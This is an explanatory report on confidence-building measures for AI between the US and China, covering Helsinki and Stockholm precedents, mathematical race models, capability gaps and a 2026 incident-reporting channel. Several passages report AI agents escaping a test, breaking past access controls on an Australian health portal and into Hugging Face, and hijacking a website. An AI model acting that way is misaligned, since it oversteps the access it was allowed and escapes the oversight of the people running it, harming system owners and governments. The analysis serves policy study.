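# Confidence-building measures in AI between rival powers: sharing information, funding safety together and owning stakes in each other's firms

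## What confidence-building measures are and how they differ from bans

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are arrangements that make rivals less likely to fear or misread each other. Rivals may share information, observe each other's activities or tie their interests together, but the measures don't limit what either side may build. The United States, the Soviet Union and their allies developed CBMs during the Cold War to lower the risk of a war that neither bloc wanted. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed similar measures for artificial intelligence.

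On 18 June 2026 an AI agent from the US company OpenAI got past the access blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, was researching public medical spending. Australian systems failed to detect the breach, and OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the company as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect that the breach was deliberate, but a Chinese ministry that found the same traces on its own server would have had to guess whether somebody in the United States had sent the agent.

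The guess would be hard, because deliberate intrusions with AI tools happen too. In December 2026 US officials suspected hackers linked to China of using one such tool against several US agencies (Gulf News, *US agency breaches raise alarm*), an allegation the Chinese embassy rejected. Technical evidence may settle only part of the question. When an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the company could tell that an autonomous agent had driven the whole attack (Geo News, *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*, 2026), but its first public notice did not name OpenAI as the source (The Spokesman-Review, *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own to hack another tech firm*). Rival governments follow these cases, and China's Ministry of State Security has publicly criticised the slow disclosure of another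 episode with runaway OpenAI agents (Global Times, *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*).

### What the measures do

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines CBMs in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) as actions, by one state or several, that build trust and prevent inadvertent military conflict, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. Published lists divide them in different ways, and many measures fit under more than one heading. For a designer the most useful division is by function:

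- **Communicate.** One side can ask the other what is happening and get an answer. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis.
- **Declare.** One side tells the other about its own systems, tests or plans in an agreed format. Advance notice of military exercises is the classic case.
- **Allow observation.** The rival sends people or instruments to look for itself.
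- **Pool work.** Both sides carry out or pay for a task together, such as safety research.
- **Tie interests together.** Each side acquires something it would lose if the other came to harm, for example shares in the other's firms.

Counting shareholdings as confidence-building measures (CBMs) stretches the usual meaning of the term, which developed in a military context, but there is some precedent. In *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, a survey of the practice after the Cold War, Krepon argued that lasting peace also requires CBMs in commerce, because they create dealings that both sides come to value and find harder to reverse.

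Krepon also separated measures by how much political will they need. Hotlines and notices of exercises, which he called conflict avoidance measures, need little, since any prudent leader wants to avoid an accidental war. India and Pakistan agreed in 1992 to notify each other of exercises involving more than 10,000 troops, and leaders on both sides saw the value of such steps. But Pakistan put off agreed exchanges of military bands and joint mountaineering trips, which its officials had come to regard as cosmetic and politically damaging. North and South Korea started by negotiating a very ambitious package, which they implemented poorly. Krepon advised rivals with little trust to begin with small steps that each side finds some value in, even if for different reasons.

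### Why precautions can frighten a rival

CBMs address what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself look to the other like preparation for attack. Suppose a US laboratory trains a model to find flaws in American software so that engineers can repair them. Chinese officials see that it could also find flaws in Chinese software, so they fund their own model. US officials then take the Chinese project as proof that they were right to hurry. Both governments end up less secure, even though both may have wanted only to defend themselves.

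A state can deter a rival by showing strength, or reassure it by showing that it does not mean to attack. Ashford (2021), in *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals*, observed that US policy had leaned heavily towards deterrence, and that in Washington "reassurance" mostly meant reassuring allies. CBMs are a form of reassurance aimed at adversaries.

In AI the dilemma also affects safety. A developer must divide limited staff, computing power and time between testing and containment, which make a system safer, and capability, which makes winning more likely. Fear of a rival pushes this safety-performance trade-off towards performance. CNAS warned that countries might cut short their testing because they expected others to deploy first, and that this expectation could be self-fulfilling. Its historical examples come from wartime, when such pressure is greatest. Competition may have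 hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines and ballistic missiles that matured only after the war. These examples make the mechanism plausible for armies but are weaker evidence about companies in peacetime, although CNAS also cited self-driving cars and airliner autopilots as civilian cases in which the rush to market seems to have raised the risk of accidents.

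Safety and performance research do not always compete. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) noted that the two are largely separate. A model's ability to generate information about nuclear physics is a capability, and its refusal to give specific details about building a bomb is a safety mitigation. Developers can therefore share work on the refusal while keeping the capability to themselves. Most proposals for AI CBMs depend on this separation. The separation holds better for knowledge than for time, because a laboratory that receives a rival's safety test for free still has to spend days running it and perhaps months fixing the problems it reveals. Race models can be used to study how large a lead or how much hostility it takes before a developer skips that work.

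### Two kinds of ban, and numerical limits

The word "ban" covers two quite different rules in debates about AI.

A ban on development forbids anyone bound by it from building or using certain systems. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) holds that a total ban on military AI is unworkable but that states could ban some applications if they clearly define what is forbidden and can verify each other's compliance. A ban between rivals also needs the consent of both.

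A ban on dealings forbids a country's own companies and citizens to sell to a rival, invest in it or work with it. A government can impose such a ban alone, and the rival remains free to build whatever it can. The Spokesman-Review reported that in June 2026 the White House, citing national security, barred the US company Anthropic from releasing its models to anyone who was not a US citizen, and later lifted the restriction. Like a ban on dealings, the order restricted a domestic company, but it applied to all non-citizens rather than only to rivals.

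A ban on development usually depends on declarations and inspections, so CBMs can help prepare for one. A ban on dealings can make some CBMs illegal, especially joint research and shareholdings, but still allow a hotline.

Numerical limits, a further category, permit an activity up to an agreed ceiling, such as a number of missiles or troops or, in AI, an amount of computing power for one training run. Like a ban on development, they restrict what each side may have, and they also need counting rules. Rivals that fail to agree on numbers can still agree on CBMs. From 1973 to 1987, the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries negotiated over cuts to their forces in Central Europe without reaching an agreement. *Success or Failure?* (Lachowski and Rotfeld, 2002) contrasts those talks with the CBMs of the same period, which survived and grew.

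### Helsinki and Stockholm

The idea took formal shape in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which brought together the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania. Its 35 members signed the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), which includes a short document on CBMs. The document's stated purpose was to reduce the danger of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities", particularly where states lacked clear and timely information. Members agreed to give notice of large manoeuvres, stating their purpose, area, duration and the forces involved. Lachowski and Rotfeld call these measures very modest, and the Soviet Union accepted them reluctantly.

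Eleven years later the same states agreed on much stronger terms in CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers | Voluntary invitations, on the host's conditions | Compulsory invitations to all members, from 17,000 troops |
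| Yearly calendar | None | Yes, with longer notice for the largest exercises |
| Inspection | None | On request, with no right of refusal |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip of 250 km along the European border | Everything west of the Urals |
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding |

The inspection rules show how much detail a working measure needs. A state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it. The other state had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. A dispute over whether the request was justified could not delay the inspection. The host could close off sensitive sites, and it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state.

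Stockholm also comes close to being a limit rather than a CBM. States promised not to hold exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless they had listed them in the previous year's calendar, and exercises of more than 75,000 required an additional year's notice. The rule prevented states from holding large exercises at short notice, but it set no ceiling on the size of an army or an exercise.

According to the history of the talks in the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), negotiators debated for eighteen months whether to adopt the general declarations that the Soviet side preferred or the concrete measures that NATO wanted. Agreement became possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspection on its territory. Three decades earlier, it had treated President Eisenhower's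 "Open Skies" proposal for aerial inspection as an attempt to legitimise spying.

### How the idea came to AI

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) proposed CBMs as one model for managing the risks of competition in military AI in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Horowitz and Kahn (2021) made the case for CBMs to a new US administration in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, and developed the argument in a journal article that October. CNAS also set out possible measures in 2021, including rules of the road for autonomous vehicles and more openness about how militaries test their systems.

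In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on extending confidence-building measures (CBMs) from weapons to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Shoker and colleagues wrote up the resulting list of measures, which ranges from crisis hotlines to shared evaluations. They valued CBMs for being easy to negotiate, often voluntary and easy to revise as the technology changes, but acknowledged that they are also easy to discard.

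The European precedent applies only partly to AI. Lachowski and Rotfeld attribute its success to conditions including a small number of actors, a common fear of inadvertent war and a standing forum for negotiation. The United States and China may share the fear. But the CSCE states commanded the armies whose exercises they announced, whereas private companies build most foundation models, so governments cannot declare or open up much without those companies. Tanks are also easier to count than software capabilities. The record is discouraging in cyberspace too, the area that includes intrusions like the one in Australia. CNAS found that states had not agreed on basic definitions, that some wanted to avoid any limits on their behaviour, and that the United States, China and Russia had no clearly shared interest there.

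### Three aims that are easily confused

Proposals for AI confidence-building measures tend to conflate three aims. The first is to reduce accidents, in which AI systems do harm nobody intended. The second is to reduce misreading in a crisis, so that a government does not respond to an accident as if it were an attack. The third is to reduce racing, which means going faster or taking more risk because of what a rival is doing or seems to be doing.

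Much of the founding literature is about accidents and misunderstandings. Horowitz and Kahn distinguished three risks in an October 2021 article, and Shoker and colleagues adopt their definitions. In an accident, a system malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, leaders or operators inflame a situation by using a system inappropriately. In unintentional conflict, uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave prevents states from signalling clearly. The aim was not to slow the competition, and the abstract of Horowitz and Kahn's earlier article recommends cooperation to reduce inadvertent conflict "while still pursuing US military leadership".

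A confidence-building measure can therefore succeed without changing the race. If the Australian portal had been Chinese, a phone call from Washington on the day OpenAI discovered the breach might have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding. But the call would not have kept the agent out or given either country's laboratories a new reason to slow down.

Older cases suggest the same. China and India had a series of CBMs for their disputed border, but fighting still broke out there in 2020. CNAS judges that the agreements probably reduced deaths, since both sides mostly kept to a norm against using firearms. In Europe, countries made progress on notifying each other of military exercises during the years when talks on troop cuts failed. Neither case proves that CBMs have no effect on racing, because nobody can observe how the competition would have gone without them.

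Confidence-building measures could in principle either reduce or increase racing between rivals. A government that learns its rival is testing thoroughly has less reason to skimp on its own tests, but it may feel freer to hurry if it trusts a hotline to contain the consequences of an accident. Incidents could become rarer, or a crisis could end well, whether racing had increased or decreased. Evidence of less racing therefore has to come from how fast the two sides develop their systems and what risks they accept in doing so.

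### Official, semi-official and unofficial talks

Rivals can discuss such measures through official talks between their governments or armed forces, which diplomats call Track 1. Participants in these talks can commit their states. One example is the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). CNAS sees an advantage in holding such talks privately, since officials can ask direct questions with less pressure to look strong in public. States need Track 1 talks most when trust is lowest, but that is also when they are hardest to arrange.

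In Track 2 talks, academics, former officials and other experts meet unofficially, without authority to make commitments. The Dartmouth Group brought American and Soviet experts together during the Cold War, and Indians and Pakistanis founded the similar Neemrana Group in 1991. Because nothing said in these talks binds a government, participants can explore ideas that a diplomat could not raise. Some participants later take office. CNAS notes that the talks' non-binding nature also limits their benefits.

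Track 1.5 talks fall between track 1 and track 2. Serving officials attend in a private capacity alongside people from outside government. The format suits AI because companies hold much of the technical knowledge, and officials can hear it without opening a negotiation. However, the other side may not know whether an official is suggesting a personal idea or passing on a message from their government. Participants in track 1.5 or track 2 can work out what counts as an incident and what a notice should contain, but governments still have to adopt the text and tell their duty officers to use it.

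## Working out what drives the race before choosing a measure

Whichever kind of talks the two sides hold, the people drafting a measure need to know why their countries are racing, because a step that calms one race can speed up another. Published test results may persuade a country that is far behind to stop gambling. A country that is close behind may learn from the same results that one more shortcut would put it ahead. Four questions help to tell such cases apart:

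- How wide is the gap in capability?
- How decisive is a small lead?
- How much does each side fear the other's success?
- What does each side know about the other's capability, and about its own?

These questions correspond to the main quantities in a family of mathematical race models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised the model to allow for luck and applied it to states. The models show whether a measure is likely to raise or lower the risk of a disaster, and which assumptions would reverse the answer, but they cannot forecast the odds of one.

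### How the model works

Armstrong and colleagues give each team a capability, a number that measures how good it is at building AI. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance equals its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance wins and builds its AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

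Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 minus enmity, so a team does not mind who wins when enmity is 0 and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

In this original version the better performer always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced the certain win with odds:

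P₁ = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here P₁ is the chance that side 1 wins, k₁ and k₂ are the two sides' performances, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and m is decisiveness. If side 1's performance is 0.2 higher than side 2's, side 1 wins 50% of the time at a decisiveness of 0, 55% at 1, 77% at 6, and 98% at 20.

The payoff that side 1 can expect combines the two ways in which the race can end well:

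payoff₁ = s₁ × P₁ + (1 − η) × s₂ × P₂

The letter s stands for safety and η (eta) for enmity. Disasters add nothing, because their value is 0.

A small example shows where the temptation to cut safety comes from. Suppose both sides choose a safety level of 0.5, enmity is 0.9 and one side is 0.2 behind in capability. If decisiveness is 6, the laggard raises its payoff from 0.15 to 0.17 by cutting its safety to 0.4. If decisiveness is 1, the same cut lowers its payoff from 0.25 to 0.22, because the extra danger outweighs a very small improvement in its odds. The leader can do the same arithmetic and has to expect the laggard's cut. The model's solution is an equilibrium, a pair of safety levels at which neither side would gain by changing its own level alone.

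The last ingredient is information. Each side draws its capability at random from a range that both know, and the model then has three versions:

- **No information.** Neither side knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since organisations knew their resources but did not know how hard the problem was.
- **Private information.** Each side knows its own capability but not its rival's.
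- **Public information.** Both sides know both capabilities.

### When both sides know the gap

The public version has a simple solution if decisiveness is so high that the better performer surely wins:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and (gap ÷ enmity)

The formula follows from the laggard's two options. To win, the laggard must set its safety level below the leader's by slightly more than the gap, which gives it a payoff of about the leader's safety minus the gap. If it lets the leader win, it gets the leader's safety multiplied by (1 − enmity). Overtaking is worthwhile only if the leader's safety exceeds the gap divided by enmity, so the leader sets its safety at exactly that level.

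With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.11 and a disaster risk of 89%. A gap of 0.8 gives a safety level of 0.89 and a risk of 11%. The same formula gives the disaster risk for other combinations:

| Enmity | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.4 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89% | 56% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are not forecasts for any real race, and nobody has measured enmity between two governments on the model's scale from 0 to 1. The pattern is more useful than the numbers. When the sides are nearly level, lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the risk by only nine percentage points, compared with 36 points at a gap of 0.4. By this logic, measures that lower enmity, such as giving each side a financial stake in the other's success, would achieve little in a very close race unless they changed attitudes drastically.

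Full precautions reduce performance by one unit, so a gap of 1 means the leader could take every precaution and still match a rival that took none. A designer can estimate the gap by dividing the leader's lead in months by the delay that thorough safety work would cause. If the lead is four months and the work would take a year, the gap is about a third.

### When disclosure lowers the risk and when it raises it

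In the model, telling rivals about each other's capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close they are. If they learn that they are far apart, the laggard sees that shortcuts will not win it the race, and the leader has room to be careful. If they learn that they are close, both cut their precautions drastically.

Under secrecy, each side knows only its own capability, and a more capable side takes more care because it expects to win anyway. In the limiting case with two sides, a side's safety equals its capability divided by (1 + enmity), up to a maximum of 1. A weak side takes more risk because it assumes it is behind, but it wins only if its rival is also weak, so a reckless winner is fairly unlikely. When both sides' capabilities are public, even a very strong side becomes reckless if it sees that its rival is equally strong.

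Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues computed an example, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, in which public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and riskier when it is above. This is because two sides that know they are evenly matched react strongly to any change in the odds. As decisiveness falls and luck plays a larger part, a shortcut gains them much less, so both quickly restore their precautions. Sides that can't see each other's capabilities respond more slowly because each already expects some gap between them.

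In the same example, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of just under 50% under both private and public information as decisiveness grows without limit. Disclosure therefore adds risk mainly in races that are quite decisive but still leave some room for luck. If capabilities vary more widely, for instance from 0 to 2, public information remains riskier even at the limit.

In both versions of the model, ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge. If neither side in the example just given knew even its own capability, the risk at the limit would be only 20%. This finding is hard to use because no agreement can make a laboratory forget how good its systems are. In practice, the designer of a CBM must choose between private and public knowledge, and disclosure is usually safer unless small leads are decisive.

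### The missile gap and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the model with four historical races, one for each combination of gap and information. The table gives their judgement of the risk the laggard took in each race.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low | Missile race of the 1950s: high |
| Public information | Space race: high | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

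In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and give way. But he offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind but couldn't tell by how much, so it hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly shared its real capabilities.

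The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in October 1957, was a demonstration nobody could doubt. President Eisenhower had not prioritised speed in the American satellite programme, partly because the United States underestimated Soviet progress. After the launch, he gave priority to the delayed Vanguard project. An American satellite test failed in December, and the first success came in January 1958. Both countries now knew they were close, and the United States, which was slightly behind, rushed to catch up.

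The missile case supports the model less well than it first appears to. The Soviet Union had nowhere near the hundreds of missiles that the US Air Force expected, so a false belief largely drove the United States. The model allows for uncertainty but not for false beliefs, so neither side can be fooled by a bluff. A bigger problem is that American production did not slow down after 1961. The United States had discovered that it led by ten to one, yet it went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. If knowing about a wide gap makes a leader relax, production should have slowed. The record also covers only the number of missiles, not how carefully anyone built them.

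Sputnik fits better, although the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Besides revealing the gap, the launch humiliated the United States and probably made losing seem worse, which in the model's terms raises enmity.

The two calm cases have other explanations too. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, but it had few rivals able to start one. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but stayed out of the race under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty gave its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a country that raced for a weapon risked strong international retaliation. The history makes the mechanisms plausible but doesn't test them, because there is only one case in each cell and the cases were chosen to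 illustrate the theory.

### How wide the gap between China and the United States is

Estimates made in 2026 of the gap between the best Chinese and American models range from a few weeks to about eight months. Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The model looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but about eight months behind on the Center's own set, which included unpublished tests (CAISI, 2026). *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks for open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models trailed the best closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones.

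Private tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot train for questions they have not seen. But a testing body that belongs to one of the rivals is not neutral. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI saw the gap widening, while the independent index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis showed it fairly steady.

The gap also differs by field. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the leading American models in mathematics, but the gap is larger in offensive cyber skills. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months overall in May 2026, and six to seven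 months in cyber skills in October. The cyber figure may matter more for an arms race, because those are the skills a rival government has most reason to fear.

The measured gap also depends on the date. Moonshot released the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. The engineer Sebastian Raschka calculated that it then matched an American model from 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, simply because no better open model had come out. Gaps measured in points change even faster. In October a Chinese commentator, 佘 (2026), reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the new model would cut the gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to 3. By early December EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put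 the model 11 to 12 points behind again.

The gap seems steadier over a longer period. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that released Chinese models lag by three to eight months. The lag could grow because Chinese laboratories face export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it might reach nine months.

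Whether a lead of three to eight months is wide depends on how long thorough safety work would take, and there is no agreed figure for that. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. When Qian asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?", none had a clear answer. The model does give one in its limiting case, where the leader can take full precautions once its lead is at least as long as the delay they cause multiplied by enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, a lead of eight months would allow nearly nine months of safety work, and a lead of three months would allow a little over three.

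The closest race, however, may be among American firms rather than between the two countries. Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the Artificial Analysis ranking in fourth place, and 佘 described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as taking turns at the top. When an American laboratory is deciding whether to skip a test, its nearest competitor is another American laboratory. In the public version of the original model, the leader's safety depends only on its distance from the runner-up, so an agreement with Beijing that left the American firms racing each other could leave the pressure to skip tests unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams increases the danger in most conditions.

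### Decisiveness, fear and knowledge in the same race

Decisiveness is harder to observe than the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how certain participants are that effort will bring success. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready. The United States then vastly increased its spending and went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

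By this measure AI has become more decisive. The Decoder noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models speed up their own research, and a lead that helps to produce the next lead could become very hard to close. But the United States has led for three years without yet shutting China out, and Chinese developers have repeatedly come within a few months of the frontier. 佘 estimates that Moonshot's K3 cut the lag from more than a year to about four months. That record suggests a small lead in released models has so far had limited lasting value. It is much weaker evidence about a future system that could improve itself or disable an opponent's defences.

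Beliefs about decisiveness can do damage even when they are wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid progress could lead states to cut corners for no benefit. Their example, in 2023, was the excitement about language models when many experts expected human-level AI to be decades away. That example has dated quickly, as Kimi K3 has since completed a whole simulated network attack without help in one of its ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The warning still applies to claims that a particular month or model will settle the contest.

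In the model, enmity depends on how hostile the two sides are and how much the winner would gain at the loser's expense. A better fighter jet changes the balance between two bitter enemies only slightly, so enmity over that technology stays fairly low. In American debate, AI rates high on both factors. Amodei treats a Chinese lead as a serious harm even if the Chinese system works safely. Chinese fears are harder to judge from public statements. 佘 presents American complaints about distillation as attempts to discredit Chinese firms, which suggests resentment but does not show how Beijing would rank a safe American success against a shared disaster. That ranking is worth exploring in unofficial talks, because Armstrong and colleagues point out that enmity could in principle exceed 1. A side would then prefer a disaster to its rival's success, and few CBMs could do much.

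Chinese AI capabilities are more visible to the United States than American capabilities are to China. American evaluators can download open-weight Chinese models and test them freely, whereas the leading American models are closed, and outsiders can use them only through services the developers control. Neither country can test what the other keeps inside its laboratories. Capabilities in this race are therefore partly private and partly public information.

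Better measurements have not produced shared beliefs either. In July 2026, government testers found Kimi K3 far behind in cyber skills. That same month, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the gap between the United States and China had shrunk to a few weeks, according to Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera*. Chinese state media have their own reasons to announce a close race, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Qian argues that many Americans discount the benchmarks because they suspect a hidden Chinese advantage, and that they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. The implicit American goal is then always a larger lead. The missile race was similar, including after 1961, when an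 accurate count did not slow the side that was ahead.

On these readings, enmity is high, the gap is moderate, and how decisive a lead would be is disputed. There is a good case for letting both sides learn more about each other's capabilities if the person designing the measure thinks small leads are not yet decisive. But a designer who expects a self-improving system soon should be wary of precise comparisons of strength, especially if the gap is closer to three months than to eight.

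### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that risk rises as the loser's precautions matter more, because each side then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. AI fits the relaxed version because laggards release powerful systems too, and the safeguards on Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when testers asked. A measure that improved only the leader's safety would not reduce the risk from laggards' systems.

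The model holds capability fixed, but real laggards learn from leaders. The Decoder reported that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, while Moonshot attributes its progress to its own design work. If copying explains part of that progress, the leader's advances also help the laggard advance, and the gap depends on how well the leader guards its systems. A leader might also share technology in return for restraint, a bargain that Emery-Xu and colleagues mention but do not model.

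The model also fixes what each side knows, whereas governments choose what to reveal, and they bluff and spy. Espionage probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Decisiveness stays constant and both sides agree on it, whereas one government may think the finish line is near while the other thinks there isn't one. The race happens once, so neither side can reward the other's restraint with its own restraint later, which is how many agreements survive. Budgets do not change, and no country can decide to stay out.

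The model also simplifies the trade-off between safety and speed that laboratories face. In the model, each unit of precaution reduces performance by the same amount, but in practice some safety work reduces it very little and some makes a product more useful. Precautions that sacrifice less performance do not necessarily lower the overall danger, since developers may respond by taking more risk elsewhere. Treating each country as a single player also leaves out competition between firms and disagreements between companies and officials.

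For CBMs, the model's largest omission is a crisis in which a government mistakes a runaway agent for an attack. Disasters in the model come only from systems that fail, so the equations leave out the value of a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel needs to reveal little about how capable either side's best systems are, and its value therefore does not depend on settling how decisive the race is.

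## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up such a channel. By early December they had not announced who would staff it or which events would call for a warning.

### From Woodside to Shenzhen

The proposal dates from November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. Xi seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, and the leaders authorised talks, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. The large American delegation came away disappointed. Four people who attended recalled in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese side had dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their officials held no further talks on AI.

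Chinese interest in the dangers grew in the meantime. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in May that both countries now worried about extreme risks. It cited the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for such risks, whose results Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered similar to his company's. The same month, Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to start a new government dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, welcomed the decision but noted that Beijing had published no clear agenda of its own, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

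On the weekend before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to El Balad's *البيت الأبيض يعلن عن قرار عاجل بشان العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*. Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues. Bessent's examples of the risks included uncontrolled behavior by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

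Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their texts differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised an exchange "in November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry did not confirm this and told reporters only that it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

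The wording could affect which incidents get reported. If American officials took "SI incidents" to mean incidents with the most advanced models, a duty officer in Washington might decide that an ordinary agent on a Chinese server fell outside the agreement, while the officer in Beijing was expecting a call. The Chinese ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two countries may therefore end up with separate civilian and military lines.

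Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models. He did not say whether the channel was already operating (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)).

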